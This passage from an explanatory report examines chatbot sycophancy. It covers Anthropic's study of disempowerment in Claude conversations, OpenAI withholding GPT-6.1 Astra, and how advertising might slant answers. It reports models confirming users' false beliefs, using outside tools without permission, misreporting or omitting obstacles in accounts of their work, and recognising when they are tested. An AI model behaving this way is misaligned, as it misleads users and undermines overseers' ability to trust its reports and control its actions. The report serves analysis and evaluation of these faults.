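That comparison is good evidence that the update caused the change in behaviour. The emergency change to the system prompt is much weaker evidence about the cause, because an instruction can suppress behaviour learned in training. The evidence that the thumbs ratings in particular were responsible is also weaker, because neither account reports retraining the model without them, which would have shown how much they contributed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, but it remains the company's early judgement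 about several changes made together.

OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations that the update affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a small share would have involved many people.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with the company's own chatbot on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They measured how often a conversation could lead a person to form false beliefs ("reality distortion"), make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call all three *disempowerment*.

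Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. For example, when a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease, the potential for reality distortion is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

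| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

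When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. For example, it told some users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". The next most common fault was giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. Claude rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Fact-checkers can't look up claims of this kind, such as whether someone's former partner still loves them.

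These conversations also differ from the savings example because the direction came largely from the users, who mostly asked for Claude's verdict, accepted it and built on it. A bank that instructs its chatbot to sell pushes every customer in the same direction.

In a smaller number of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief (0.048%) or acted on Claude's advice (0.018%). The researchers had checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

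### What the rates measure

The true share of conversations in which Claude misleads people could be higher or lower than the published rates, and the figure of 1 in 1,300 is not an estimate of it. Opus saw only the conversations, so like other text-only detectors, it could easily miss something like the savings reply. On the other hand, some of the people in the flagged conversations may not have believed what Claude told them.

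The classifier adds its own errors. In a check against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven measures, Opus matched the rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to reveal broad patterns, but small errors can distort the rates for rare categories, as the base-rate calculation for text detectors showed. If Opus mistakenly rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe cases. The process also missed some cases. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sampling error matters much less, since the severe rate for beliefs is based on about 1,140 conversations, which puts the margin of error at around 6% of the estimate.

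The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and could not follow individual users. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one. But severe cases were more common when users were vulnerable or strongly attached to Claude, so they are probably not spread evenly and may affect fewer people more often. Sharma and colleagues also caution that other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates, because their models and users differ.

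### How users rated the conversations

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had adopted value judgements or taken actions that were not their own. Many of these users said they regretted it. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above average. Someone who believes something false usually doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to give the conversation a low rating. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear about bad advice more readily than about false beliefs.

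This doesn't show that people approved *because* Claude distorted their beliefs. They chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested separately whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. This reward model did not favour disempowering answers in the way users' ratings seemed to, but selecting with it would not have removed them either.

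Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and the people giving feedback may also have changed. The researchers could not identify the cause. OpenAI could more easily identify the cause of GPT-4o's change in behaviour, because it appeared within days of a known update that the company could reverse. Anthropic could learn more by giving its older and newer models the same user messages.

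### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests found a problem with its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said that it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

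Press reports emphasize deception more. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

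Rai, citing the Journal, attributes the phrase "deceptive behaviour" to OpenAI, but Jain's quoted remarks describe poor reporting, not an attempt to mislead. The press reports give no error rates or examples that would help distinguish the two.

The cause was also unknown. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the model's behaviour had worsened. It also reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, sometimes by using outside tools without permission. Training that rewarded finished tasks might have encouraged both the unauthorised tool use and the model's inaccurate reports, but this is speculation.

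After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users went well. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, and OpenAI did not need to know the cause of the model's behaviour to make it.

OpenAI has since released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes their system card, which says they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Models that OpenAI did release therefore have a related reporting fault. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may be a poorer guide to how it behaves with customers.

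Monitoring real use could help fill that gap. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. If it published how often the model's reports contradicted its logs, outsiders would have a rate based on real work.

### Advertising and the source of a slant

A company's commercial aim, an operator's instruction and a tendency learned in training can all slant an answer, together or separately. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT, but its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and it attributed GPT-4o's flattery to training. A bank that built its savings chatbot on a model that flatters users could add a sales instruction as well.

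The distinction matters for disclosure when chatbots carry advertising. A company that sells advertisements in its chatbot has a commercial reason to favour sponsors, whether or not it does so. If the company promises that advertisers do not influence answers, users can check that each advertisement appears in a labelled box, but they can't see how the model wrote the answer above it.

The company could keep sponsors' names out of the system prompt and still break its promise. If training rewards the model for purchases, it may learn to recommend the kinds of product that sponsors sell, without any information about who the sponsors are. The company may also test two versions and launch the one that earns more, much as OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o because users liked it. A useful disclosure would therefore cover any effect of advertising on the instructions, the training reward or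 the choice of which version to launch.

An independent auditor could test part of the promise by having the company assign sponsors at random, as Salvi and colleagues did with books. If the chatbot described products more favourably when their makers were sponsors, advertising would be influencing its answers. But this test would not detect a model that had learned to encourage spending in general, because such a model would recommend buying something whoever the sponsor was.
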